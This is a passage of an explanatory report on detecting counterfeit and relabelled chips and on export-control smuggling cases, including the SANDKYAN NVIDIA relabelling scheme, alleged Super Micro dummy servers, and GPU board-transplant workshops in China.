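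Solvents attack the new ink or the coating beneath it. They fail when a counterfeiter has used no coating, and on some parts they would also remove a genuine marking, which is why GAO's laboratory left half the purchases out of the ordinary solvent test. Mehraban and colleagues at Oklahoma State cite hobbyists who found that wiping chips with acetone was inconclusive. But on one of GAO's purchases, a stronger solvent uncovered the remains of another manufacturer's name and a different part number, which the counterfeiter had evidently covered without fully removing. If a lot code survives too, a laboratory can identify the batch as well as the type of part, though nobody reported finding one on GAO's parts.

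An electron microscope gives a much closer view of the surface and can show fine damage from sanding or grinding. It exposed ten of the twelve purchases, but it shows only that someone altered the surface, not what was there before.

X-ray fluorescence identifies the chemical elements in a part. Half of GAO's purchases had contacts without any lead, although the military specification required at least 3 per cent. On two of them, the top and bottom of the contacts also had different compositions, so the laboratory concluded that someone had extended the contacts. X-ray imaging shows the size of the die and the layout of the wires around it inside an unopened package. It is most useful for comparing chips that are supposed to be identical. In one purchase, it revealed dies of different sizes in chips with the same marking. It would not reveal a false date on a chip of the right type, because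 the inside would look correct.

GAO's laboratory did not list acoustic imaging among its tests. This technique sends ultrasound into a part and records the echoes from boundaries between materials. The echoes can show where layers have separated, which is evidence of earlier use because separation may happen when someone overheats a chip while taking it off a board. They can also sometimes show the outline of an old marking under a new coating, which may give the chip's original type or even its batch.

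Electrical tests measure whether a chip behaves as its marking promises, and they can work very well against one particular fake. Mehraban and colleagues measured the supply current of 13 genuine and 8 counterfeit amplifier chips. The genuine ones drew 1.89 milliamps on average, with a standard deviation of 0.135, and the counterfeits drew 0.42, with a standard deviation of 0.023. Dividing the gap between the averages by the sum of the two standard deviations gives

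(1.89 − 0.42) / (0.135 + 0.023) ≈ 9.3.

A cut-off at 0.63 milliamps is therefore about 9.3 standard deviations from both averages, which should make mistakes extremely rare for chips like those the researchers measured. But when students used the test in class, some counterfeits passed it and then failed in the finished circuit. These probably came from other batches, as counterfeiters don't all use the same chip.

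A used chip of the correct type is even harder to catch with electrical tests, because it may work properly. Akhoundov reports that 24 per cent of the suspected counterfeits in ERAI's 2025 data had passed electrical testing and 12 per cent had failed it. ERAI apparently had no electrical result for the rest, so two-thirds of those with a known result had passed. The true share of counterfeits that pass could be higher, because companies often don't report the tests that a part passed. It could also be lower, because ERAI classes a part that failed only an electrical test as "nonconforming", and some of these parts are presumably counterfeit.

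A diverter's relabelled chip could be even more likely to pass testing, because a powerful processor marked as a weaker one will probably meet the weaker one's minimum specifications. To catch it, the tester would have to check whether the chip performs better than its marking implies.

Most of these tests require access to the chip's surface or its contacts, but one experimental method works on the whole board. *PDNPulse* (2022) describes measurements of a board's power supply network that distinguished counterfeit from genuine FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. On one type of board, a single cut-off produced both false alarms and misses. On another, the researchers removed and resoldered all the chips, including the genuine ones, and the resoldering caused no errors. If they had resoldered only the counterfeits, the method might have been detecting new solder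 rather than a different chip.

### Reading the die

Opening the package is the most informative and most destructive test on GAO's list. A laboratory exposes the die with corrosive chemicals or a cutting tool, then examines its patterns and lettering under a microscope. This usually ruins the chip, so the laboratory opens only a sample of the chips.

Testing a sample can miss counterfeit chips, especially if the seller chooses the sample. If one chip in ten in a large batch is counterfeit, a random sample of 18 will contain no counterfeits about 15 per cent of the time (0.9 to the power of 18). The Senate Armed Services Committee describes how a Chinese supplier picked 18 memory chips for testing and, after they passed, sold the defence contractor L-3 Communications more than ten thousand others that turned out to be counterfeit. L-3 noticed the problem when the part's failure rate rose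 from 8.5 to 27 per cent, according to the committee's hearing record.

Some of the chips GAO bought contained dies that did not match their markings. Two memory chips contained dies with a competitor's name and a different part number. Another purchase contained two kinds of die, only one of which matched the part number on the outside. In other purchases, chips supposedly from one lot contained similar dies from different revisions of the design. One manufacturer said it was "very unusual" to find two production runs of dies in the same lot.

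Three of the twelve purchases passed this test, and all three were sold as the same memory chip. At least one of them had the right type of die, and only the date on the outside was false. Reading the die could not have exposed the false date, because the date code shows when the factory packaged the chip and isn't part of the die's design.

The lettering on a die is strong evidence of the chip's type, and a counterfeiter can't change it without opening the package. But the lettering is part of the design, so it is the same on every die of a given revision and can't be used to tell apart individual chips or customers' orders. The copyright date shows only the earliest possible year of manufacture. The two dies from the competitor were dated 1986 and 1992, but the factory could have kept making the same design for many years afterwards.

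An investigator who reads such a die can therefore ask the right manufacturer about the right product, instead of asking the company named on the package. But the die has no visible copy of the lot code, so the trace usually stops at the model.

### Graphics cards with false processors

The same fraud has reached graphics cards used for games and AI work. NVIDIA's RTX 4090 contains a processor called AD102, and the older and cheaper RTX 3080 Ti contains one called GA102. *Scam Nvidia RTX 4090 uses a relabeled RTX 3080 Ti GPU* (Tom's Hardware) describes how the repair shop NorthWest Repair took apart a supposed RTX 4090 and found a GA102 inside. Someone had polished off the processor's original marking and engraved "AD102" with a laser.

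The two processors have compatible contacts, so either can go on many of the same boards. Their dies are nearly the same size, at 628 and 608 square millimetres according to TweakTown's *There's a new GeForce RTX 4090 scam*. According to Tom's Hardware, only the position of a resistor on the package's base distinguished the relabelled processor from a real AD102. The marking on these processors is on the exposed back of the die, while the circuit is on the side facing the board. Polishing the back leaves the circuit's artwork intact, but to read it the repairer would have had to detach the die or image it through the silicon. Checking the small parts around the die was much easier, though it showed only the processor's model and not which card it had come from.

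Tom's Hardware's *Customer sends four RTX 4090s to a repair technician* describes a Chinese repairer who received four RTX 4090s that a customer had bought for 10,000 yuan (about $1,394) each, and found that three were fakes with processors from the older RTX 30 series. The forgers had erased the markings on the processors but not the small QR codes, as TechSpot's *Repair technician finds three of four RTX 4090s were fakes* also reports. The code sits in the bottom left corner of the package's base on a real RTX 4090 and slightly higher on the older cards. The repairer used only the position of the code, which shows the processor's generation. If the code contains a number that NVIDIA has linked to a sale, it would be far more useful to an investigator than the resistor, but neither article says what it contains.

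More careful forgeries leave less evidence of the original parts. Tom's Hardware's *RTX 4090 sent for repair is a sophisticated fake* describes a card examined by NorthWest Repair whose processor and memory chips all had correct logos and part numbers. The microscope showed that someone had shaved down the memory chips, and the small capacitors around the processor were arranged differently from those on a real RTX 4090. The repairer could therefore rule out an AD102, but the article does not identify the original processor or memory chips.

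Other forgers take less care. Tom's Hardware's *Scammers in China sell $222 RTX 4090 with fake GPU die* (2026) describes a card whose "processor" was a piece of plastic that had no QR code and carried a date code for 2030. As with GAO's memory chips, the date alone showed that the marking was false.

None of these fake cards worked. That may be because working cards don't go to repair shops, but it also fits Akhoundov's suggestion that advanced AI components are harder to counterfeit because they are so complex. Unlike a seller out to cheat one customer, a diverter has to deliver a processor that works. Tom's Hardware notes that polishing and re-engraving an AI processor can damage it, so remarking one to get it past customs risks destroying it, while putting a false sticker on the box or board does not.

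## Nvidia processors relabelled as SANDKYAN

In 2025, workers in a New Jersey warehouse stuck labels with the brand name SANDKYAN on NVIDIA AI processors. Federal agents searched for the brand online and found no sign that it existed. Prosecutors allege that the labels were part of a scheme to smuggle the processors to China. Investigators broke up the alleged scheme in Operation Gatekeeper. According to The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026), the Justice Department revealed the case in December 2025, on the same day President Trump said he would let NVIDIA sell the H200, one of its advanced processors, to China.

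Most of the public detail is in two affidavits by special agents of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces American export controls. O'Neill (2025), in *Criminal Complaint*, sets out the case against Fanyue Gong, the owner of a New York technology company. Fox (2025), in *Criminal Complaint*, sets out the case against Benlin Yuan, who runs the American subsidiary of a Beijing IT company. Both men have pleaded not guilty. The affidavits present only the government's side and need to show only probable cause, so their claims about Gong and Yuan are still allegations.

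### From Lenovo to the warehouses

The ring allegedly used straw purchasers, people who pose as the real customer while buying for someone else. One was Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman who has pleaded guilty. The Wire China reports that his shell company, Hao Global, bought processors from the computer maker Lenovo. His first order, in October 2024, was for $10.8 million of baseboards, large circuit boards that each hold up to eight GPUs. He ordered 60 of them. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the user was American, but the actual buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A courier flew the goods from New York to Singapore and then to Hong Kong, apparently without any relabelling.

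The buyer for the second order was Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company. It wired Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January 2025. Two days later, Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on 300 baseboards costing $55.6 million, which he said were for an AI company in Thailand. In February, BIS agents detained the first 32 in Atlanta. Hsu then switched to a network of warehouses around New York City, where the relabelling took place.

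Lenovo told The Wire China that Hsu had falsified his identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. Nothing in the court documents indicates that Lenovo took part in the scheme.

### Which labels the workers changed

The workers relabelled both the cartons and the processors inside them. The table combines what O'Neill and Fox report about the goods in the New Jersey warehouse.

| Identifier | Reported change |
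|---|---|
| Export papers | False descriptions, such as "adapter module" |
| Carton labels | New labels with a false description and origin, and new product numbers, carton IDs, serial numbers and QR codes |
| Anti-tampering tape on the cartons | Someone put other tape over it |
| NVIDIA name and barcodes on the processors | Workers removed NVIDIA labels and stuck SANDKYAN labels over product codes |
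| Serial numbers stored in the devices | None |

An undercover agent saw workers removing labels and covering product codes. Where a code was only covered, an investigator may be able to peel off the false label and read the genuine one underneath. In the workers' group chat, someone asked for the measurements of a GPU and explained that two labels had to cover "the barcode and NVIDIA trademark". O'Neill doesn't say what the barcodes contained, but NVIDIA's customer guide describes a barcode on each GPU's serial number sticker, so the workers probably hid genuine serial numbers as well as the brand.

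Neither affidavit mentions anyone altering a number inside a device. On 29 April 2025, a member of the chat reported finishing 60 units. These were apparently baseboards finished in one day, a pace that is plausible for applying stickers but not for modifying electronics.

Stickers alone still made some hardware hard for agents to identify. Fox lists 23 detained NVIDIA baseboards as "unknown part and model due to label modifications". Agents might have identified them by installing them in a suitable server and reading the stored data, but he doesn't say whether anyone tried.

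The 23 boards that BIS could not identify were probably A100s, an older NVIDIA processor. The smugglers' own inventory listed 91 H200 baseboards and 43 A100 modules. BIS also counted 91 H200 baseboards, but only 20 A100 baseboards, and adding the 23 unidentified boards makes 43. The inventory's other entries, two servers and 29 "motherboards", add up to the 31 servers that BIS detained. This comparison indicates the type of the boards, but does not identify the individual units or who sold them.

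### How the buyers checked the goods

When agents removed the goods on 13 May, the people waiting for them thought the undercover agent had stolen them. A week later, a man who claimed the goods began negotiating with the agent. He eventually offered $1 million for their release but insisted on an inspection first.

According to Fox, Yuan supplied the names of six inspectors, at least four of whom worked for his company. He also allegedly agreed to have them keep quiet about where the goods were going. On 27 May, the inspectors opened every box while undercover agents watched. The inspectors carried instructions with photographs of NVIDIA labels and of baseboards relabelled SANDKYAN, and compared each box's contents with the inventory. Fox doesn't mention them checking serial numbers or switching anything on. The inspection confirmed that the goods looked right and that none were missing,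 and the $1 million arrived in a government-controlled account soon afterwards.

The labels were clearly not meant to deceive the buyers. The photographs they brought to the inspection gave agents evidence that the buyers knew SANDKYAN baseboards were NVIDIA products. Three trucks came for the goods the next morning, and BIS openly detained them.

### How agents connected the goods to the scheme

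It isn't clear who first alerted the agents, according to The Wire China. On 10 May 2025, a representative of the logistics company that leased the warehouse told them that it held 14 pallets and that 26 more were on the way. The representative had watched so-called engineers "inspect" an earlier shipment and seen that the contents were marked NVIDIA, and gave the agents photographs and delivery orders. Two days later, one of the workers told the undercover agent in Mandarin that they were changing the labels for "export purposes" and that the products had no problems.

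The same worker later told agents that Gong had hired and paid him and that he had relabelled goods for Gong four or five times. Agents had arrested him on an immigration charge, so he had a reason to please them, but the chat messages support much of his account. The chat group's name translates as "stick labels in warehouses", and O'Neill quotes messages in which Gong told members when to work and posted the address of the warehouse that the undercover agent visited.

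The chat also contained a work schedule with shipping numbers that began with "SD", in the same format as those on the warehouse's delivery orders. The smugglers had covered NVIDIA's identifiers but still needed to track the pallets, and their own numbers helped agents connect the messages to the goods.

Agents found little sales paperwork in the warehouse. There was one invoice, for 100 H200 GPUs sold to an Australian company, and discarded packaging held two bills of lading that named a retailer in Massachusetts as the seller. In June, while planning what to tell BIS, Yuan's colleagues allegedly drafted a document saying they could not explain how they had obtained 100 H200 cards "belonging to another owner", the same quantity as on the invoice. Hsu's purchases were easier to trace because shipping records showed his processors leaving the seller's distribution centre and reaching the same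 logistics company's New York warehouse in March.

Export records linked the false description to the Hong Kong buyer. From 12 March to at least 13 May, a New York shipping company declared goods as an "adapter group", "adapter module" or "adapter board" that needed no licence. It left the export classification code blank and gave an air freight facility near Toronto's airport as the destination. The supposed exporter was a Colorado company, but its address was a shared office where nobody had heard of it. Papers for a March shipment listed 23 pieces of "Sandkyan Adapter Group" as sold by the Colorado company to the Hong Kong logistics company. Agents believe these were NVIDIA GPUs. They are probably right, but they inferred this from the matching description because the shipment had already left.

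Agents had better evidence for a separate batch of 85 A100s worth about $663,000, because one of Yuan's employees was secretly helping them. Another alleged conspirator told the employee to cut the NVIDIA labels off 85 small packages, reseal the larger boxes and put new shipping marks on them. The employee removed the labels and gave them to the agents. Yuan allegedly objected to the fake replacement labels, and the employee understood that Yuan thought they would look suspicious.

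Someone put false labels on the shipment anyway. Agents followed it to another New Jersey warehouse and found it labelled as "contactor controllers", with a packing slip for a company in Germany. After their visit, the paperwork changed, and the shipment was booked to Taiwan instead. The agents detained it and opened all 26 boxes on 10 June. Sales records showed that a Singapore company had bought these GPUs from the Massachusetts retailer. The relabelling did not stop agents from tracing the GPUs, because they knew what the goods were before anyone removed a label.

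### Whom the labels deceived

A SANDKYAN label would probably not fool a customs officer who knew what an NVIDIA baseboard looked like. A little research would also expose it, since no such brand existed. The labels also differed on the country of origin, which was China in one version described in the chat and Taiwan on the cartons that agents saw.

The labels were more likely meant for people who would see only the outside of a box or glance inside. A customs officer comparing a carton with its declaration would find an adapter described on both, and a carrier would have no obvious reason to ask for an export licence. Employees of the New York shipping company told agents that the boxes they sent to Canada contained "adapters". O'Neill describes false information about the type and origin of goods as a common way to avoid inspections. That false information distinguishes the SANDKYAN labels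 from the unmarked boxes and moved serial number stickers that prosecutors allege in a separate case involving the server maker Super Micro, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*.

The disguise probably delayed detection, though it is hard to say by how much. The shipping company filed its "adapter" declarations for two months before agents removed the goods. But neither affidavit mentions a customs officer who opened a carton and believed the labels, so the false declarations may have been enough without the labels. As far as anyone has reported, Hsu's first shipment reached Hong Kong with its original labels. BIS caught a later one in Atlanta, but the published accounts don't explain how.

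Relabelling also made the scheme easier to discover. The goods had to wait in an American warehouse while workers opened them, and the ring had to involve many more people. The group chat had 20 to 30 members, and the logistics company's staff could see what the workers were handling. False papers alone might have been safer for a seller with no warehouse staff to worry about.

The labels could also have protected Hsu if a processor later turned up in China, by hiding its serial number. NVIDIA could in principle have looked up that number and directed investigators to Lenovo, whose records might then have led to Hao Global. But an investigator could still get the number by peeling off the label or reading the copy stored in the device.

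### What the dollar figures measure

Prosecutors use three large sums in this case, and adding them together would count some of the same goods and money twice.

The largest figure, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas' *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, is at least $160 million. It covers the GPUs that Hsu and others exported or tried to export between October 2024 and May 2025, so it is not the value of what reached China. The Wire China reports that Hsu initially agreed to buy more than 7,000 GPUs from Lenovo for about that amount, while O'Neill and Fox put his company's purchases at $60 million or more. Much of the $160 million may therefore be orders that he never completed.

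The prosecutors' office also says the operation seized more than $50 million in GPUs, but MLex's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (2025) describes the $50 million as NVIDIA technologies and cash. The affidavits account for about $31 million, which covers the 85 A100s and $30.3 million in goods from the New Jersey warehouse. The 32 baseboards from Atlanta would add about $6 million at the average price of Hsu's order, leaving at least $13 million unexplained.

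The other $50 million refers to wire transfers from China. Prosecutors say Hsu and Hao Global received more than that amount to help fund the scheme. Some of it presumably paid for processors that prosecutors also count in the $160 million.

### Where the prosecutions stand

Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities on 10 October 2025. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison and remained free on bond, with sentencing due on 18 February 2026. The Wire China's article, published on 1 March, mentions his plea but no sentence.

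Gong faces up to 10 years in prison for conspiracy to smuggle goods, and Yuan faces up to 20 for conspiracy to violate export controls. Both were in custody when prosecutors announced the charges. In June 2026, Judge Kenneth Hoyt delayed the trial in a Houston NVIDIA smuggling case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). This is probably the case against Gong and Yuan, whose jury trial was also due to be held in Houston. Hoyt also dropped a demand that prosecutors hand over internal White House records about the decision to allow some chip sales to China.

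On 1 December 2026, EconoTimes reported that a court had excluded key evidence in one of five NVIDIA smuggling prosecutions. The five include the Houston case, but EconoTimes does not identify the case in which the court made the ruling. The ruling can't be the part of Judge Hoyt's June order about White House records, because that part concerned what prosecutors had to disclose, not what they could use at trial. It is therefore unclear whether a court has excluded any of the evidence about the SANDKYAN labels.

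## Genuine serial numbers moved onto dummy servers

The SANDKYAN labels hid what a shipment contained. In a larger case, American prosecutors allege that smugglers put stickers with the maker's serial numbers on replica servers and showed them to inspectors, because the real servers had already gone to China.

Prosecutors in New York unsealed the indictment on 19 March 2026, charging three men with conspiring to divert AI servers to China. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the server maker Super Micro Computer and sat on its board. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The indictment does not name the manufacturer, but Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) confirms that all three were associated with the company. Sun has since pleaded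 guilty, but the claims about Liaw and Chang are still allegations.

### From the factory to unmarked boxes

The U.S. Department of Justice press release *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that Liaw and Chang had executives at a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1", order servers as if for its own use. The servers, many of them assembled in the United States, allegedly went to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1, before a logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* places the buyer in Thailand and says the servers went to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which denies receiving them.

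Between 2024 and 2025, Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth, a fifth of the total, went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The timing fits a message that Fortune (2026) quotes from the indictment, in which Liaw wrote about NVIDIA GPUs: "Let us run fast before May 13!"

It is unclear how many servers this money bought. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* quotes an FBI official referring to "hundreds of servers", but the department's other release has "significant quantities" in the same quotation. "Hundreds" looks too low for the whole scheme, since even 1,000 servers would have cost $2.5 million each. In the SANDKYAN case, Hsu's order priced a baseboard for up to eight GPUs at about $185,000. A complete server costs more, but probably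 not 13 times as much.

### How the orders got past the compliance staff

Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious as Company-1's orders grew, and they put holds on shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarises the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds. Chang allegedly helped to produce false lease agreements that made it look as though Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

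Gerut (2026) reports in *Supermicro's co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China* that Company-1 eventually became one of Super Micro's 15 largest customers. She quotes David Rybicki, a lawyer not involved in the case, who describes a "Potemkin warehouse" that the compliance function apparently failed to detect. That is a little harsh on staff who had stopped shipments and demanded audits. Their main difficulty was that the evidence they asked for came from the people they suspected, one of whom allegedly helped to arrange the visits.

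In 2024, after Ernst & Young resigned as Super Micro's auditor, a board member reviewed 11 export transactions. She found no evidence that anyone at the company was trying to evade export rules, Gerut reports. The review may not have covered any of Company-1's orders.

### The maker's audit in August 2025

In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes. Prosecutors allege that the team was looking at dummies, which the Justice Department describes as non-working replicas, and that the real servers had already left for China. The department says the defendants staged "thousands" of dummies in all, and it has published photographs of some in a warehouse that Company-1 rented. Nobody has published a breakdown of the 2,107, so the count could have included some real servers.

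The count probably did not cover everything Company-1 had bought. If 2,107 servers accounted for the full $2.5 billion, each would have cost about $1.19 million, more than six times the price of one of Hsu's baseboards. The auditors may have been checking only some of the orders. If they were supposed to account for every order, the shortfall alone should have been a warning.

At least one auditor did not see the servers in person. According to Scannell's *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*, Sun sent photographs and videos of the staged servers to an auditor who was "off-site enjoying entertainment paid for" by Company-1. EconoTimes differs slightly, reporting that the auditor was away and staying with a buyer. Chang had also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, who may be the same person.

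The published accounts mention a count and some pictures, but not anyone reading a serial number, opening a server or switching one on. The auditors may have done more than these summaries report. A replica could be counted or photographed without a genuine sticker. Pictures are a particularly weak check on quantity, because whoever takes them can photograph the same replica more than once.

### The Commerce Department inspection in December 2025

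The second inspection was a post-shipment verification, in which the Commerce Department checks that exported goods are where they should be. According to EconoTimes, a recording made on 18 December 2025, the day before the inspection, shows people using a hair dryer to swap serial number stickers. The Justice Department identifies two of them as Sun and another broker. They unboxed dummies, removed and attached labels and serial number stickers on the dummies and the boxes, and repacked the dummies in Super Micro boxes.

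Some of these dummies had already been used in the August audit, and the swap suggests that they now needed different serial numbers. A post-shipment verification normally checks particular exports, so the officers were likely to bring a list of serial numbers. Dummies with no stickers, or with stickers from another order, would not have matched it.

EconoTimes reports that Sun also allegedly answered the inspectors' questions while posing as an assistant at a law firm that represented the buyer. According to The Indian Express, the indictment accuses him of making false statements to a Commerce Department officer about servers that were no longer there.

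The public record doesn't show whether the officers believed him. The Justice Department says only that the dummies were part of "an attempt to pass" the inspection, and it unsealed the charges three months later. The recording came from surveillance cameras, but the department doesn't say who owned them or when investigators obtained the footage. If investigators had it before the inspection, the officers may have already known that the servers were dummies.

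The footage is much better evidence of the fraud than anything on the servers, because it shows two people preparing the replicas. It would be just as damaging if every sticker had been perfect.

### Where the stickers came from

Press reports disagree about where the stickers came from. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis write that the smugglers took labels and serial numbers from the real machines and put them on the dummies. Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro employees accused of smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware* also describes numbers moving between real hardware and dummies. eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* says the stickers came off both genuine server boxes and dummy servers before the two men reattached them.

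The Justice Department's wording is more cautious than any of these. The department says the men used the hair dryer "to remove and affix labels and serial number stickers", but does not specify what they removed them from or whether any were copies.

By 18 December the real servers had allegedly gone to China, so the men in the recording were probably not peeling stickers off real machines. They could have been using stickers that someone had saved when the logistics company repacked the servers. The original boxes are another likely source. The servers left in unmarked boxes, and the dummies later went into Super Micro's boxes, so at least some of the original packaging had evidently stayed behind, probably with its labels still on. The men may also have been removing old stickers from the dummies to make room for new ones.

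Most likely, therefore, at least some of the box labels were genuine, and so were many of the stickers on the dummies. It would be odd to remove labels so carefully if anyone could reprint them. But nothing published rules out that some were copies.

A copied sticker with a genuine serial number passes the same database check as the original. Whether the smugglers moved or copied the sticker matters more for identifying the real server in China. If they moved it, the server has lost its outside serial number, and an investigator who finds it has to read the numbers inside. If they copied it, the real server may still have its original sticker and share a number with the dummy, though the inspector in Southeast Asia would see only the copy.

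### Why a matching number misleads

Unlike an erased marking, a transferred label gives an inspector no sign that anything is wrong.

If an inspector scans the sticker on a dummy, the manufacturer's database will correctly show a real server of the right model, sold to Company-1 on the right date, but the scan establishes only where the sticker is. Scanning more stickers does not help, because if all 2,107 units were dummies with correctly transferred stickers, every scan would still match.

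The transfer gives much less protection once a server is found in China, because the serial numbers inside it could still lead back to Company-1. No published account alleges that anyone altered those internal numbers.

### Switching on a random sample

An inspector can test whether the servers start up instead of relying on their serial number stickers. A non-working replica cannot start, and the inspector does not need to test all 2,107 units to discover the substitution.

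If every unit is a dummy, switching on one is enough. If only 10 per cent are dummies, each randomly chosen unit has a 90 per cent chance of being real. The chance that 30 such units are all real is 0.9 multiplied by itself 30 times, so the chance of finding at least one dummy is

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96.

This formula treats each choice as independent. An inspector who never picks the same unit twice does very slightly better, and the table below allows for that.

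| Dummies among 2,107 units | Chance that 30 random units include a dummy | Units to test for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100% | 1 |
| 1,054 (50%) | Over 99.9% | 5 |
| 211 (10%) | 96% | 29 |
| 105 (5%) | 79% | 58 |
| 21 (1%) | 26% | About 280 |

Sampling is therefore very good at exposing a warehouse full of replicas and poor at finding a few missing servers. If all 30 units worked, the inspector could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 10 per cent were dummies, but up to about 200 servers could still be missing. If all 30 failed, the inspector could be equally confident that at least 90 per cent were dummies.

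EconoTimes reports that prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people in August 2026 and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with NVIDIA's B300 processors had entered China. The report mentions no dummy servers. But if someone had replaced those 74 servers with replicas, switching on four of the 130 at random would have had about a 97 per cent chance of exposing the fraud.

These figures assume that the inspector can choose units freely from the whole stock and that a replica cannot pass the test.

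It can be hard for an inspector to choose freely which machines to test. Chang allegedly worked with Company-1's executives to manage access during audits, and a host who controls access can steer an inspector towards a few working machines. L-3 Communications had a similar problem with its memory chips, because the supplier picked the 18 that were tested. An inspector should draw units at random from a complete list and test them immediately, since a host who learns the selection a day early has time to swap the stickers again. Random selection also doesn't protect against an inspector who is working with the host or who accepts a video instead of visiting.

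Working lights and fans are very weak evidence that a server is real, and a cheap computer hidden inside a replica could display a false list of GPUs. The inspector should therefore connect trusted equipment, give the server a calculation that needs the GPUs it is supposed to contain, and compare the serial numbers it reports with the sales records. That comparison would also catch a working server of a cheaper model with a sticker from another server. A stronger test would have each processor prove its identity cryptographically.

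A failed test doesn't prove fraud, because real servers can arrive broken and a warehouse may not have the power or cooling to run them. The inspector could open any server that fails and look for the GPUs, which would settle most cases quickly. Unpacking and powering 30 large servers takes much more work than scanning stickers, but the expense is small for a customer that has bought $2.5 billion worth of them.

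Keeping the servers in storage was also a warning sign, and noticing it required no test. AI servers are expensive and lose value quickly, so a genuine buyer has little reason to leave thousands of them in a warehouse. The false leases were presumably meant to allay that suspicion, and a visit to the supposed data centre might have revealed more than a second visit to the warehouse.

EconoTimes reports that on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced licence requirements for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. Under such a rule, a company like Company-1 would have to satisfy officials before the servers were shipped, though it could still show them false leases.

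### Where the case stands

Sun first pleaded not guilty. On 8 October 2026, he pleaded guilty in a Manhattan court as part of a deal with prosecutors (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). According to The Indian Express, he admitted four conspiracy counts: export control violations, smuggling, defrauding the United States and obstructing justice. The original indictment included only the first three.

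EconoTimes instead refers to a plea agreement of 12 November. Both accounts almost certainly describe the same plea, because they give the same number of counts and the same sentencing date, 8 September 2027. The October date is well supported, since MLex's *Supermicro consultant pleads guilty in US to role in AI server diversion* was already citing newly unsealed court documents on 9 October. The court may have published the agreement on 12 November, or the parties may have signed a revised version that day.

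Under the agreement, Sun must provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask for it. He is under home detention in New York.

Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is free on a $5 million bond. In April, Judge Edgardo Ramos set his trial for 2 November 2026, according to ServerNews' *Соучредитель Supermicro с соучастником отрицают участие в контрабанде ИИ-чипов NVIDIA в Китай* ("Supermicro co-founder and accomplice deny involvement in smuggling NVIDIA AI chips to China"), and Tom's Hardware still gave that date in October. On 16 November, two weeks after the original trial date, Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* still described the allegations as unproven in court. On 1 December, EconoTimes reported that Liaw was due in court on 3 May 2027. The court has probably postponed the trial, although EconoTimes does not call the May appearance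 a trial.

Chang has not appeared in court. Prosecutors say he lives in Taiwan, and they consider him a fugitive.

Super Micro is not a defendant and describes itself as a victim. Gerut (2026) reported in August that a board-led investigation had found no evidence that current senior managers knew about the scheme. That finding does not cover Liaw, who resigned after his arrest. Singapore is separately investigating possible false declarations about server purchases. Its home affairs ministry complained in November that Super Micro had given only limited cooperation, which the company disputes.

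Sun's plea makes the government's account of the diversion much more credible, but it does not prove what Liaw knew. If prosecutors call Sun as a witness, he could also explain where the stickers came from.

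## Graphics processors moved to new boards and coolers

Workshops in China take working graphics processors off gaming cards and solder them to new boards. The processors lose the serial numbers of the cards they came on, unlike the dummy servers, which allegedly had genuine serial numbers but no working processors. The old boards go to scrap or to a second-hand market.

Most of the reports concern the GeForce RTX 4090 and its successor, the RTX 5090. The United States restricts exports of both cards to China, where AI developers want them mainly for their large memory. NVIDIA builds some cards itself and sells them as Founders Editions. It also sells processors to partners such as Gigabyte and Palit, which put them on their own boards.

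### From forum photographs to production lines

The reports begin in late 2023, soon after the United States restricted the RTX 4090. Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090* relays the account of a Chinese forum user who had visited a card-recycling factory. Workers there removed the processor and memory chips from each card and put them on a more compact board with a blower cooler, which uses one fan to push hot air out of the end of the card. A blower card takes up two expansion slots in a computer, while many RTX 4090s take up four.

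That report is based on forum photographs, some of which show pallets of Gainward and Palit cards. The photographs are decent evidence that a workshop had many cards, but they can't show how many it converted.

Workshops then began to double the memory. An ordinary RTX 4090 has 12 memory chips of 2 gigabytes (GB) each, all on one side of the board, so going from 24 to 48 GB requires a board with room for 12 on each side. A Russian YouTube channel, My Computer, took apart a 48 GB card and found that layout on a board much like the older RTX 3090's, according to Tom's Hardware's *Blower-style RTX 4090 48GB teardown reveals dual-sided memory configuration*. A Russian shop was selling the card for about $4,400. The teardown is much better evidence than a photograph of a pallet, but it covers only one card.

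A skilled technician can do this work outside a factory. Tom's Hardware also describes a kit, sold in China for about $142, with a blower cooler and a board that already has most of the small components in place. VIK-on, a Russian technician, used one to convert an MSI card on camera. With 12 extra memory chips at $24 each, the upgrade costs $430, and the finished cards sell for around $3,320 in China. The buyer still needs the original card, good equipment and considerable soldering skill.

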